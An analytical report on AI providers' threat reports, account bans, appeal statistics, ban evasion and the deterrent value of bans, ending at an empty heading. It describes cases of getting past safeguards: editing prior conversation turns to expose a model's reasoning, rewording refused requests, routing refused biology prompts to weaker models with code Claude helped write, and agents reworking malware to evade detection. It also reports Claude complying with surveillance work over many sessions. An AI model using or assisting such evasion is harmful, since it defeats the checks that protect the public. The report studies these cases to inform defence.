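Banned users of Claude can appeal. OpenAI's description of the scam network doesn't mention any appeals, and organised scammers have little reason to appeal if they can open new accounts. OpenAI says only that it took steps to make it harder for the scammers to regain access.

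The last step is to use what investigators learned to improve detection. For most of the influence operations in its September report, Anthropic built detections around each group's "behavioral signature", its characteristic way of working, which is harder to change than an email address. It also launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

Detecting violations sometimes leads a company to restrict its API as well as ban accounts. Several Chinese AI companies had been using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning, the working it does before an answer, so that they could train their own models on it. A common technique was to edit the earlier part of a conversation so that Claude would reveal its reasoning. Banning accounts was not enough, because when Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts attributed to Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic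 to another. With its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic stopped all new API accounts, including those it has not yet identified as fraudulent, from changing the messages, instructions or tools that come before Claude's reasoning.

### What threat reports contain

OpenAI's report on the scam network has sections on the actor, their behaviour and the impact. Anthropic's case studies follow a similar plan with more technical detail. Most give the group a code name beginning with GTG, for "generative threat group", and describe who was probably behind it, how they used Claude and what Anthropic did. The five biological cases are identified only by number, and Anthropic withholds the names of the research institutions and their countries. Many of the other case studies list indicators of compromise, such as web domains and network addresses, that defenders can search for in their own records. For influence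 operations, Anthropic rates the audience reached on a six-category scale.

Martin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts had largely applauded Anthropic's September report, and that it analysed campaigns in more depth than OpenAI's reports but lacked broader figures on how much misuse Anthropic was detecting. Anthropic chose the report's cases because they were notable and novel, and says they are not typical.

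The reports usually omit the facts needed to calculate the time to ban. Even the cases with the most dates leave a gap:

| Operation | How the provider found it | Accounts | Start of violations | Date of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodian scam network (OpenAI) | tip from WhatsApp | not given | not given | "earlier this year" |
| Russian drone swarm (Anthropic) | internal investigation | nine | mid-May 2026 | not given |
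| Chikungunya platform (Anthropic) | blocked request | not given | not given | May 2026 |
| Bangladeshi fake news (Anthropic) | internal investigation | 29 | not given | not given |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage (Anthropic) | not given | not given | not given | not given |

The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted by the end of August, so the drone project can have run on Claude for at most about three and a half months. The French agency's network of fake news sites may have lasted longer than Anthropic's description suggests. Anthropic says it disrupted the network "early, before it could build an authentic audience", but it dates the first signs of coordination to 11 September 2025, and the report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards. If both dates are right, the ban came at least eleven weeks after those signs, although Anthropic may have noticed them only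 later, when reviewing the evidence. By the time of the ban, the network had published at least 8,913 articles. Few real people seem to have read them, so the ban could be early in terms of audience even if it was late in terms of articles published.

In its section on weapons, Anthropic defines "disrupted" as banning every account that it could link to the actor, so accounts it failed to link could remain open after an operation that it counts as disrupted.

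Providers do not know how many operations they miss, but their reports contain some clues. Cases that began with outside tips suggest that the provider's own systems had not flagged the activity, or had flagged it without anyone following up. Anthropic also acknowledges that in one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions without intervention.

Providers have reasons to say little about the cases they detect. Details of detection can teach offenders what to avoid, and disclosure brings bad publicity. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that companies will stop sharing such cases unless governments or others encourage or require them to (quoted by Martin). The concern about teaching offenders is persuasive for individual cases but weaker for aggregate figures, since an attacker would learn almost nothing from a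 median time to ban about how the provider finds accounts.

### How long GTG-20006 ran

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's name for a Russian espionage group that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The targets included government ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

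The group had automated much of its work. AI agents registered web domains, sent phishing emails and checked whether security products had detected the group's malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected, then staged it for use again. Human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows. The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that could offer them malicious software.

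Anthropic does not say when the group first broke the rules or when it was banned. Microsoft (2026) investigated what appears to be the same campaign from the victims' side. It calls the group Storm-2945 and considers it part of Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic connects the hotel attacks to Microsoft's findings. It also lists Windows malware called CloudSyncSvc, which fits Microsoft's description of malware that installs itself as "Cloud Sync Service".

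According to Microsoft's report, Storm-2945 had been running AI-assisted operations since February 2026 and attacking hotel networks since early May, and the intrusions were still going on when Microsoft published the report on 31 July. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help but does not say which company's models the group used at any stage.

If the group used Claude from February and was still using it when the hotel attacks began in May, it had access for at least about three months. If Anthropic acted only at the end of August, the access lasted about seven months. The period could have been shorter if the group started using Claude only in May, or longer if it started before the activity that Microsoft dates to February. The intrusions were continuing on 31 July, so either Anthropic had not yet banned the accounts or the bans had not stopped the campaign.

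Whatever the exact time, it was long enough for the group to do serious damage that the bans could not undo. The group took mail from at least eight organisations through one of its platforms, stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, and spent several days reverse-engineering a stolen drone vision system.

### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

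Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each six-month period, along with the number of appeals and how many succeed. The percentages in this table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned, % of appeals | Overturned, % of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
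| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither of the last two columns measures the share of bans that were mistakes. The 10.6% covers only people who appealed. A wrongly banned customer probably has more reason to appeal than a reseller with thousands of throwaway accounts, so the share of mistakes among all bans may well be lower. On the other hand, reviewers may also uphold some bans that were wrong.

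Using the 0.37% figure as an error rate would mean counting every ban that nobody appealed as correct. Suppose that 5% of the bans in early 2026, or 570,000, were mistakes. If one in ten of those customers appealed and reviewers accepted about three quarters of their appeals, Anthropic would report roughly 42,000 overturned bans, as it did. It would report the same number if it had made only 42,000 mistakes and corrected them all. Anthropic could tell these cases apart by having people re-examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed, though it would still learn nothing about violators it never banned.

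Anthropic does not explain the jump in early 2026. Bans rose almost eightfold from the previous six months and overturned bans rose about 25-fold, while the share of banned users who appealed stayed at about 3.5%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become more lenient on appeal, or reversed a large batch of bans after a single error.

The counts also cover more than harmful uses. Anthropic (2025) referred only to violations of its Usage Policy when it first published them that February and when it updated them in August. From January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed its consumer and commercial terms and its Supported Region Policy, which says where people may use Claude. A banned account could therefore belong to a scammer or to someone who used Claude for homework from an unsupported country. Anthropic may have begun to count more kinds of bans, or it may only have described the same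 count more fully. In either case, Anthropic does not break the total down by rule, so the eightfold rise is not evidence that harmful use rose eightfold.

### What the provider cannot see

Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their requests or the model's answers. A classifier can still check a request as it arrives, but investigators cannot reread it later or search past requests for a pattern. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service with such an agreement to hide its content, and Anthropic reports that the platform's users were still reaching Claude through partners with these agreements after the bans in May. Anthropic has since concluded that safe access to advanced biology will require some data retention, as well as checks on who the customer is.

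Access through another company also reduces what the provider can see. Anthropic's hash matching for abuse images, for instance, covers only its first-party products. Customers can also buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which then hold the customer's account details, so Anthropic may need their help to identify or remove an offender. Unauthorised resellers offer no such help. One account that Anthropic found belonged to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Claude to draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour.

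Offenders may also use several companies' services, leaving each company with only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps divided its work among several companies' models. Claude played the fake singles and wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, while other models suggested replies for paid human workers and made profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that the studio was charging people who believed they were talking to humans.

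Tools that customers build with a model can also keep working after their accounts are closed. A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to write a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended their design work with Claude, but acknowledges that the ban did not affect the platform, which runs on the intelligence service's own computers with locally hosted models.

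### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

In 2025, journalists found a prohibited use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, that Microsoft had not confirmed on its own. Azure offers data storage and AI services such as translation. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press story, describes what happened. In February, the AP reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to the AP, the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls and text messages gathered through mass surveillance, then checked the results against its own AI systems for choosing targets. Internal Microsoft data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit.

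In May, Microsoft acknowledged selling advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war, but said an internal review had found "no evidence" that Azure was used to target or harm people.

On 6 August, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a more detailed account, reporting that the commander of Unit 8200 had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021. The unit then used Microsoft products to help develop a system that collected and analysed millions of Palestinian civilians' phone calls a day, and stored data from it in Microsoft's European data centres. On 15 August, Microsoft announced that it had commissioned a second review, this time by an outside law firm.

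In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reported the outcome to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He told them that the company's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He also said that Microsoft does not read customers' content in this type of investigation. The reviewers had examined only the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled specified ministry subscriptions, along with their storage and AI services.

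Business records can show how much storage a customer buys and where, but not whether the files contain intercepted calls. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. That limit weakens the "no evidence" finding from May, because a review that doesn't read customers' files could easily miss a prohibited use. Customers have good reason to want these commitments. A hospital or a newspaper would be alarmed if Microsoft read its files whenever someone made an allegation. As a result, Microsoft depends on whistleblowers and reporters to learn about some violations, and in this case it acted about seven months after the AP's first report.

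The remedy was also narrow. The Israeli military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell the AP how it would stop the unit from moving the work to one of them. Hossam Nasr, a former employee who had protested against the contract, called the decision a significant win but said most of the contract remained intact. An Israeli security official told the AP that the decision would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military.

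## How banned users return and what that does to a ban

A ban closes an account, but the person who held it might open a new one with different details, use someone else's credentials, or pay a reseller who already has access. They might also switch to another company's model, or to one whose weights they can download and run themselves. How long they go without access depends on the fastest route they can find, so a provider that blocks one route may gain very little.

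### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she had a second account.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the first account and sent it to human reviewers to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account for a policy violation but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

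Other accounts describe that decision as more contested. According to Mother Jones (2026), the system had flagged extensive activity by a user describing scenarios that involved gun violence, and a group of staff debated whether to notify the police before company leaders decided against it. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the people suing OpenAI claim two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. If they are right, detection and review both worked, and the failure was the company's decision not to notify the police.

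OpenAI also had a system for spotting banned users who come back, including people it had banned for violating its policy on violent activities. The system missed the shooter's second account. OpenAI found that account only after the shooter's name became public, and then passed it to the police. O'Leary does not say when the shooter opened it, so the re-entry time could be anything up to about eight months. Since OpenAI could find the account once it had a name, the information needed to connect the two accounts may have been available all along without the automated system using it.

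O'Leary promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, point distressed users to local help, get better at detecting people who evade bans, and prioritize the highest-risk offenders. It would also periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. The letter gives no targets for these promises, such as a maximum re-entry time or a share of returning users to be caught.

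OpenAI had already begun to loosen its criteria for referring users to the police. The new criteria allow for the possibility that someone planning violence won't mention a target, a method and a time to a chatbot. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June account if it discovered the account today. If the looser criteria were in force before February, a review of old bans might have brought the case up again, but the letter does not mention such a review.

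The case against making such referrals compulsory is that AI companies know too little. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* points out that police in Tumbler Ridge knew about the shooter's mental health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the chats. It predicts that a legal duty would lead companies to report ambiguous conversations as a precaution, leaving police with many referrals to investigate. The worry about volume is reasonable, but in this case the missing context is an argument for a referral, because the police already had the information OpenAI lacked.

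Canada has not settled the question. In June 2026, the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and create procedures for intervening when users may harm themselves or others (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). A coroner's inquest into the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting will examine AI's role, how the shooter obtained the weapons, and what mental health care was available in the area (JURIST, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

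The lawsuits are in a federal court in California. By November, victims' families, survivors, the province and the local school district had brought 41 of them. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss them all, arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn the police. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a psychotherapist's for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

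The judge had not ruled on dismissal by early December, but on 3 December she refused to keep the chat logs sealed. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written to the town in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police to the banned account.

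The ban has become part of the case against OpenAI. It shows that the company had reviewed the account and thought what it found was serious enough to close it, which makes it harder to argue that nobody there knew. If the courts find a duty to warn, closing an account is unlikely to satisfy it.

### Stolen keys and resold access

The Tumbler Ridge shooter returned through another account of her own, but more organised offenders often use someone else's. An API key works for whoever holds it, and customers sometimes accidentally expose their keys in public code, apps or websites.

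In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. According to Anthropic, the month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist pursued 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a dark-web search engine where anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement by name.

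Another case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. During their break-ins they also took victims' keys to AI services. For roughly three weeks, they used one victim's key and account to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

A stolen key hides the person responsible because the server checks the key, not who is using it. Suppose a thief steals an audiobook publisher's key and uses it to write malware. An investigator who opens the account record will find the publisher's name, address and payment card, but nothing that points to the thief. The publisher's ordinary requests are also mixed in with the malicious ones. The hacktivist rotated among stolen keys so that the malicious traffic blended in with the owners' own.

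Banning the publisher whose key was stolen would punish the wrong party and might shut down a product its readers rely on. The better response is to cancel the key and help the publisher replace it, but the thief then moves on to another key. The provider also has to determine whether the key was really stolen, because a customer who broke the rules could claim it was. Records on banned users, such as email addresses and card numbers, are little help because the account contains none of the thief's details.

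A stolen key may also carry its owner's permissions, so anyone holding a verified biologist's key could use capabilities restricted to verified biologists. Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One Russian-speaking group stole an AI vendor's keys and then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed.

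Many thieves sell stolen API keys instead of using them. Brokers pass the keys to unauthorised resellers, who replace them as they run out. A banned user can then buy access from a reseller, though some sellers cheat their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude" that came from a different model. Its software also stole customers' own Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

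Microsoft took a supplier of this kind to court. In July 2024 it noticed that someone was using keys stolen from its customers to generate prohibited images through its Azure OpenAI service, and in December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It called the group Storm-2139 and said that some members built the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and users made the images, including sexual images of celebrities.

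Unlike a ban, a lawsuit like this can close a supplier, which cuts off all its customers at once, and name its members, which puts them personally at risk. Microsoft said the seizure led members of the group to turn on one another. But getting from discovery to a lawsuit took about five months, and naming anyone took another two, so few providers will do this for more than a handful of groups.

### Moving to another model

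Some banned users don't need to come back because they were already using other companies' models. In October 2025, OpenAI described this use of multiple models as a growing trend. A probably Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier disruption used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. A group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware asked it about automating more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

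In another case, the work seems to have moved from one company to another. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z". The following year, Anthropic exposed an operation on Claude and published details that allowed OpenAI to link it to the same actor. It is unclear whether the actor switched to Claude because of the ban or had already been using it.

OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a case in which a refusal worked no better than a ban. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later returned and asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described the use of locally deployed models, particularly Chinese ones, which a banned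 user can still run.

These examples probably overstate how easily people move. OpenAI learned of the Japanese campaign only because the user came back, and it wouldn't normally hear from someone who gave up. Switching can also take an offender time and may leave them with a weaker model. Still, a provider needs to be clear whether it is claiming to have ended an actor's access or stopped their work, because a ban can keep them off one company's model for months while interrupting their work for only an afternoon.

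### How much access a ban takes away

A simple formula shows how re-entry affects the value of banning. Imagine an actor who always has either one working account or none. An account lasts *D* days on average before the provider bans it, and the actor then needs *R* days on average to regain access. Over *n* rounds the actor has access for about *nD* days and is locked out for about *nR*. The share of time with access is therefore

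nD / (nD + nR) = D / (D + R)

If each account lasts 14 days before the provider bans it and the actor needs one day to return, the actor has access 14/15 of the time, or 93%. The provider may ban this actor about twice a month and still block their access only 7% of the time. If returning takes 60 days, the actor has access 14/74 of the time, or 19%.

| Mean life of an account (D) | Return takes 1 day | Return takes 14 days | Return takes 60 days |
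|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 93% | 50% | 19% |
| 7 days | 88% | 33% | 10% |
| 1 day | 50% | 7% | 2% |

The share of time a banned actor has access depends only on how long each account lasts relative to how long the actor takes to return. If returning takes a day, cutting the life of each account from 14 days to 7 reduces the actor's access only from 93% of the time to 88%. To reduce it to 50%, the provider would have to ban every account within a day. A provider in that position would usually do better to make returning harder than to speed up its investigations.

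Providers don't publish either number. The cases suggest that *R* can be close to zero for organised groups, such as Alibaba when it moved its traffic from one pool of fraudulent accounts to another. Someone who already holds spare keys regains access almost immediately. The hacktivist's month is best treated as one continuous period of access, even if individual keys stopped working during it.

Spare accounts also break the formula's assumption that the actor has only one at a time. Suppose an actor runs ten accounts, each available 19% of the time, and the provider closes them independently of one another. The chance that at least one is working is 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or about 88%. If investigators can link the accounts and close all ten together, the actor has access only 19% of the time. Linking accounts can therefore reduce access more than finding any one of them quickly.

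An average can also hide large differences between users. If half of banned users return within a day and the other half never return, the first group keeps 93% of its access and the second eventually has none, but the average is about 47%. The users who give up are probably the less determined ones, so a provider could remove most violators while barely inconveniencing the most dangerous.

The formula measures how long a banned user has access rather than how much harm they do in that time. Someone with access for 19% of the year has about 70 days, which is enough for many frauds and far more than anyone needs to make a single abusive image. A two-month gap disrupts a scam much more if it depends on daily conversations with victims. *D* may also fall after a ban if the provider has learned to recognise the actor's habits, or rise if the actor has learned to hide them.

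### What identity checks change

Opening a new account is cheap when it requires only a phone number. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025, tracks what sellers charge for text-message verification of fake accounts on hundreds of online platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was about $0.26 for a US number and $0.10 for a British one. It was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face stricter identity rules.

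These prices cover many kinds of platforms and are not specific to AI accounts, but they suggest that a phone check does little to keep banned users out. For an account that lasted 14 days, verification would cost about two cents a day at the US price and about 35 cents a day even at the Japanese price. Neither amount would matter much to a serious fraudster. The prices don't show how long it takes to return, but when sellers keep numbers in stock, the delay may be only minutes.

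Checking a passport or a face should raise *R* much further, because a person can get a new phone number far more easily than a new identity. It also lets the provider ban the person, not just the account. If OpenAI had verified the Tumbler Ridge shooter's identity on both accounts, it could have linked the accounts before her name appeared in the news. This kind of check works best against someone acting alone under their own name.

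Organised groups have more ways to get around a ban. The group that sought the unreleased Claude model also ran what Anthropic calls a "fraud account factory", which passed identity checks on financial exchanges and online marketplaces and stored the verified accounts for later. Anthropic does not report that the group did this with Claude. But a group that can stockpile verified accounts gets through the checks before it is banned, so it can return with almost no delay.

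An identity check at sign-up also doesn't stop banned users from using keys stolen from customers who have already passed it. Suppose the check raises the time needed to open a new account from one day to 60, but a reseller can provide access in two days. The actor will use the reseller and, if each account lasts 14 days, will have access 14/16, or 88%, of the time, only slightly less than the original 93%. To get close to 19%, the provider would also have to block resale, for instance by finding exposed keys quickly and limiting what any one key can do.

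Identity checks mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong. They have to hand over sensitive documents, and some don't have the right ones or have good reasons not to want their name attached to their questions. A provider can reduce this burden by checking only accounts that look suspicious or that ask for riskier features. Checking suspicious accounts relies on detection, so an offender who looks ordinary may never be checked. A check tied to a feature applies to everyone who wants that feature, suspected or not.

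## Which harms each approach can prevent or limit

Banned users often return, so a provider has to decide which harms it can handle by banning accounts and which it must stop when a user makes a request. Legal economists have studied a similar choice for decades.

### Shavell's comparison and four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared two ways to control dangerous activities. Safety regulation constrains people before any harm occurs, while liability lets them act but makes them pay for any harm they cause. The choice between them depends on whether the authorities or the people doing the activity know more about the risk, whether those people could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each system costs to run.

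In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) extended the comparison to outright prevention. If it is hard to catch people who pollute a reservoir, a fence may work better than a fine. Putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be absurdly expensive, so society punishes it afterwards. The state may also be unable to tell in advance who is dangerous, such as which people carrying guns will threaten somebody. It may then do better to punish threats than to forbid carrying guns.

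A configuration lock is like the fence, and a ban is like the fine. Shavell's considerations, adapted to AI providers, suggest four tests:

1. Does the prohibited use look different from permitted use at the moment of the request? If it does, a lock can stop it without turning away many innocent customers.
2. How much harm happens before a ban can follow? A ban does more against harm that builds up over months than against harm that a single answer can cause.
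3. Can the harm be undone? Liability at least compensates victims, but a ban pays them nothing.
4. Does losing the account cost the user anything? A fine does not deter someone with no money, and a ban does not deter someone with a drawer full of spare accounts.

Cost matters too. A lock costs the legitimate customers it refuses, while a ban requires investigators and some monitoring of everyone's requests.

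### When the threat of a ban deters

The fourth test has a simple mathematical form. In the standard model that Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, set out, people break a rule if what they gain exceeds the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A ban therefore deters misuse only if

p × L > g

where *p* is the detection rate, *L* is what the user loses from a ban and *g* is what the user gains from the misuse. The model assumes that users care only about the average outcome and not about the risk itself.

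The same ban policy, enforced equally well, can deter a customer with a business to protect and have almost no effect on a fraudster. Suppose a fraudster expects to make $1,000 from a scam before the provider closes the account. A new account costs $5 and the interruption costs $100 in lost work, so the loss from a ban, *L*, is $105. That is less than the scam earns, so the policy would not deter the fraudster even if the provider caught every violator. An audiobook publisher could make the same $1,000 by breaking the rules, but would lose $200,000 of business without the API. Any detection rate above 0.5% would be enough to deter the publisher.

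Mistaken bans weaken deterrence. Suppose that reviewers wrongly clear a share *a* of the violators they examine and wrongly ban a share *b* of the innocent customers they examine. If they examine both groups equally often, the condition becomes

p × L × (1 − a − b) > g

If 10% of customers who break the rules escape a ban and 10% of those who follow them are banned by mistake, the threat of a ban is a fifth weaker than it would be without errors. Wrongful bans weaken it because a customer who may lose the account anyway gains less by following the rules.

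A ban can't be harsher than the loss of the account, so it deters less if the provider imposes it only after visible harm. Suppose one violation in ten causes visible harm. The account would then have to be worth ten times as much to the user for this policy to deter violations as well as banning for every detected violation. A ban is also equally severe for small and large violations, so a user who already expects to lose the account has little reason to avoid worse ones. Polinsky and Shavell point out that an enforcer can counter this by working harder to detect the worst acts.

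A ban that deters nobody can still interrupt what a user is doing. How much that is worth depends on the harm.

### Six harms compared

The entries in this table are judgements drawn from the cases discussed below.

| Harm | Looks different at the request? | Harm before a ban | Can it be undone? | Cost of losing the account | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biological knowledge | Often for known weapons, seldom for dual-use research | One answer may be enough | No | Low if resellers offer access | Lock, with entitlements for verified researchers |
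| Long cyber operations | Often not, because authorised testers make the same requests | Hours for one break-in, months for a campaign | Systems yes, stolen data no | Low with stolen keys | Lock for the worst requests, fast bans for the rest |
| Scams in ordinary language | Rarely | Grows with each payment | Seldom in full | Low for organised groups | Bans |
| Influence operations | Rarely | Grows with the audience | Partly, if platforms remove the posts | Low | Early bans |
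| Surveillance tools | Sometimes | Little until the tool is in use | A finished tool keeps working | High during development, low afterwards | Bans before the tool is finished |
| Copying a model | Rarely in one request, often across thousands | Grows with each answer | No | Low with fraudulent accounts | Locks on what answers reveal, plus bans on linked accounts |

### Biology and cyberattacks

The case for blocking prohibited uses through API design is clearest in biology, because nobody can take dangerous knowledge back. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a researcher in an unsupported region using Claude to plan work on highly pathogenic bird flu, including mutations associated with adaptation to mammals and airborne spread. The researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all of them with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models,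 because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was limited and mostly clerical, though the company is assessing its own safeguard. The classifiers were limiting that help long before anyone banned the researcher.

Bans did less to stop the platform behind the request for help with the chikungunya grant. Its operator regained access within days and changed the service to send biology prompts to more permissive models. A test of the new version was set to fail if a prompt that Claude would normally refuse reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research also went ahead, and Claude edited documents that described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function. Anthropic's lock kept Claude from helping with the most dangerous requests,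 but neither the lock nor the bans could keep other models from helping.

Outside the most obvious cases, harmful biology requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One orthopoxvirus grant application, which Claude drafted in an hour, proposed to find a gene that disables an immune defence and confirm that deleting it weakens the virus in mice. The same finding could help someone weaken a virus or preserve its strength. Anthropic's classifiers allowed the request because the application explicitly focused on weakening the virus. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, called such work "an incredibly nuanced situation" in an interview quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for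 surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic therefore wants to reserve its most advanced biological capabilities for trusted users.

A cyber campaign may last for months, but each break-in can be very fast. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another operation, an affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Banning these accounts within a day would have been too late for the first victim, though it might have protected later ones.

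A lock could also protect the first victim, but it would stop authorised testers, who make the same requests as attackers. There is some evidence that a strict lock drives attackers to other models. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, wanted to copy Claude Fable's cyber skills but gave up after the safeguards interfered. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic also says that only one case of misuse in its September report, a case of model copying, involved Fable or the related Mythos models. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fable 5 came out only in June and was unavailable for almost three weeks of the period covered.

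### Scams and influence operations

Scammers mostly ask AI for help with ordinary office work. In its February 2026 threat report, OpenAI describes two scams that were very likely run from Cambodia. One posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. Its staff used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, as any international company might. The other invented law firms that offered to recover money people had lost in earlier frauds. Its staff most often asked for translations, or for replies in "American English" or the style of a lawyer.

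Some requests stood out. The fake law firms produced forged bar association cards, and the dating scammers asked for daily reports giving each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to extract at the end. A classifier could block requests for the cards without inconveniencing many real lawyers, but the fake firms could still write to their victims without them.

Bans can prevent more harm here because the losses grow over time. The dating scammers demanded increasingly large payments, so closing their accounts partway through could save victims the later ones. The scammers' messages suggest that they were handling hundreds of targets at once and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. If they were taking $3,000 a day and could not carry on without ChatGPT, banning them a week earlier would save victims about $21,000.

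Influence operations are similar, except that the harm grows with the audience. The person behind the fake grassroots campaign in Kenya asked Claude for posts in batches of 50 and used the same template to market retail brands, so the format did not distinguish political requests from commercial ones. In Malaysia, the operators of a commercial election-manipulation platform negotiated blander wording after Claude refused to help, and kept building the platform.

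The text may matter less than who posts it. OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. A new network of fake accounts needs time to find readers, so an early ban can prevent most of the harm. But Russian state media already have an audience. Four people used Claude as an editorial desk for outlets including Sputnik and RT, and some of their work was on air or online before Anthropic banned them. The bans took away a useful tool, but the newsrooms could keep publishing without it.

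### Surveillance tools

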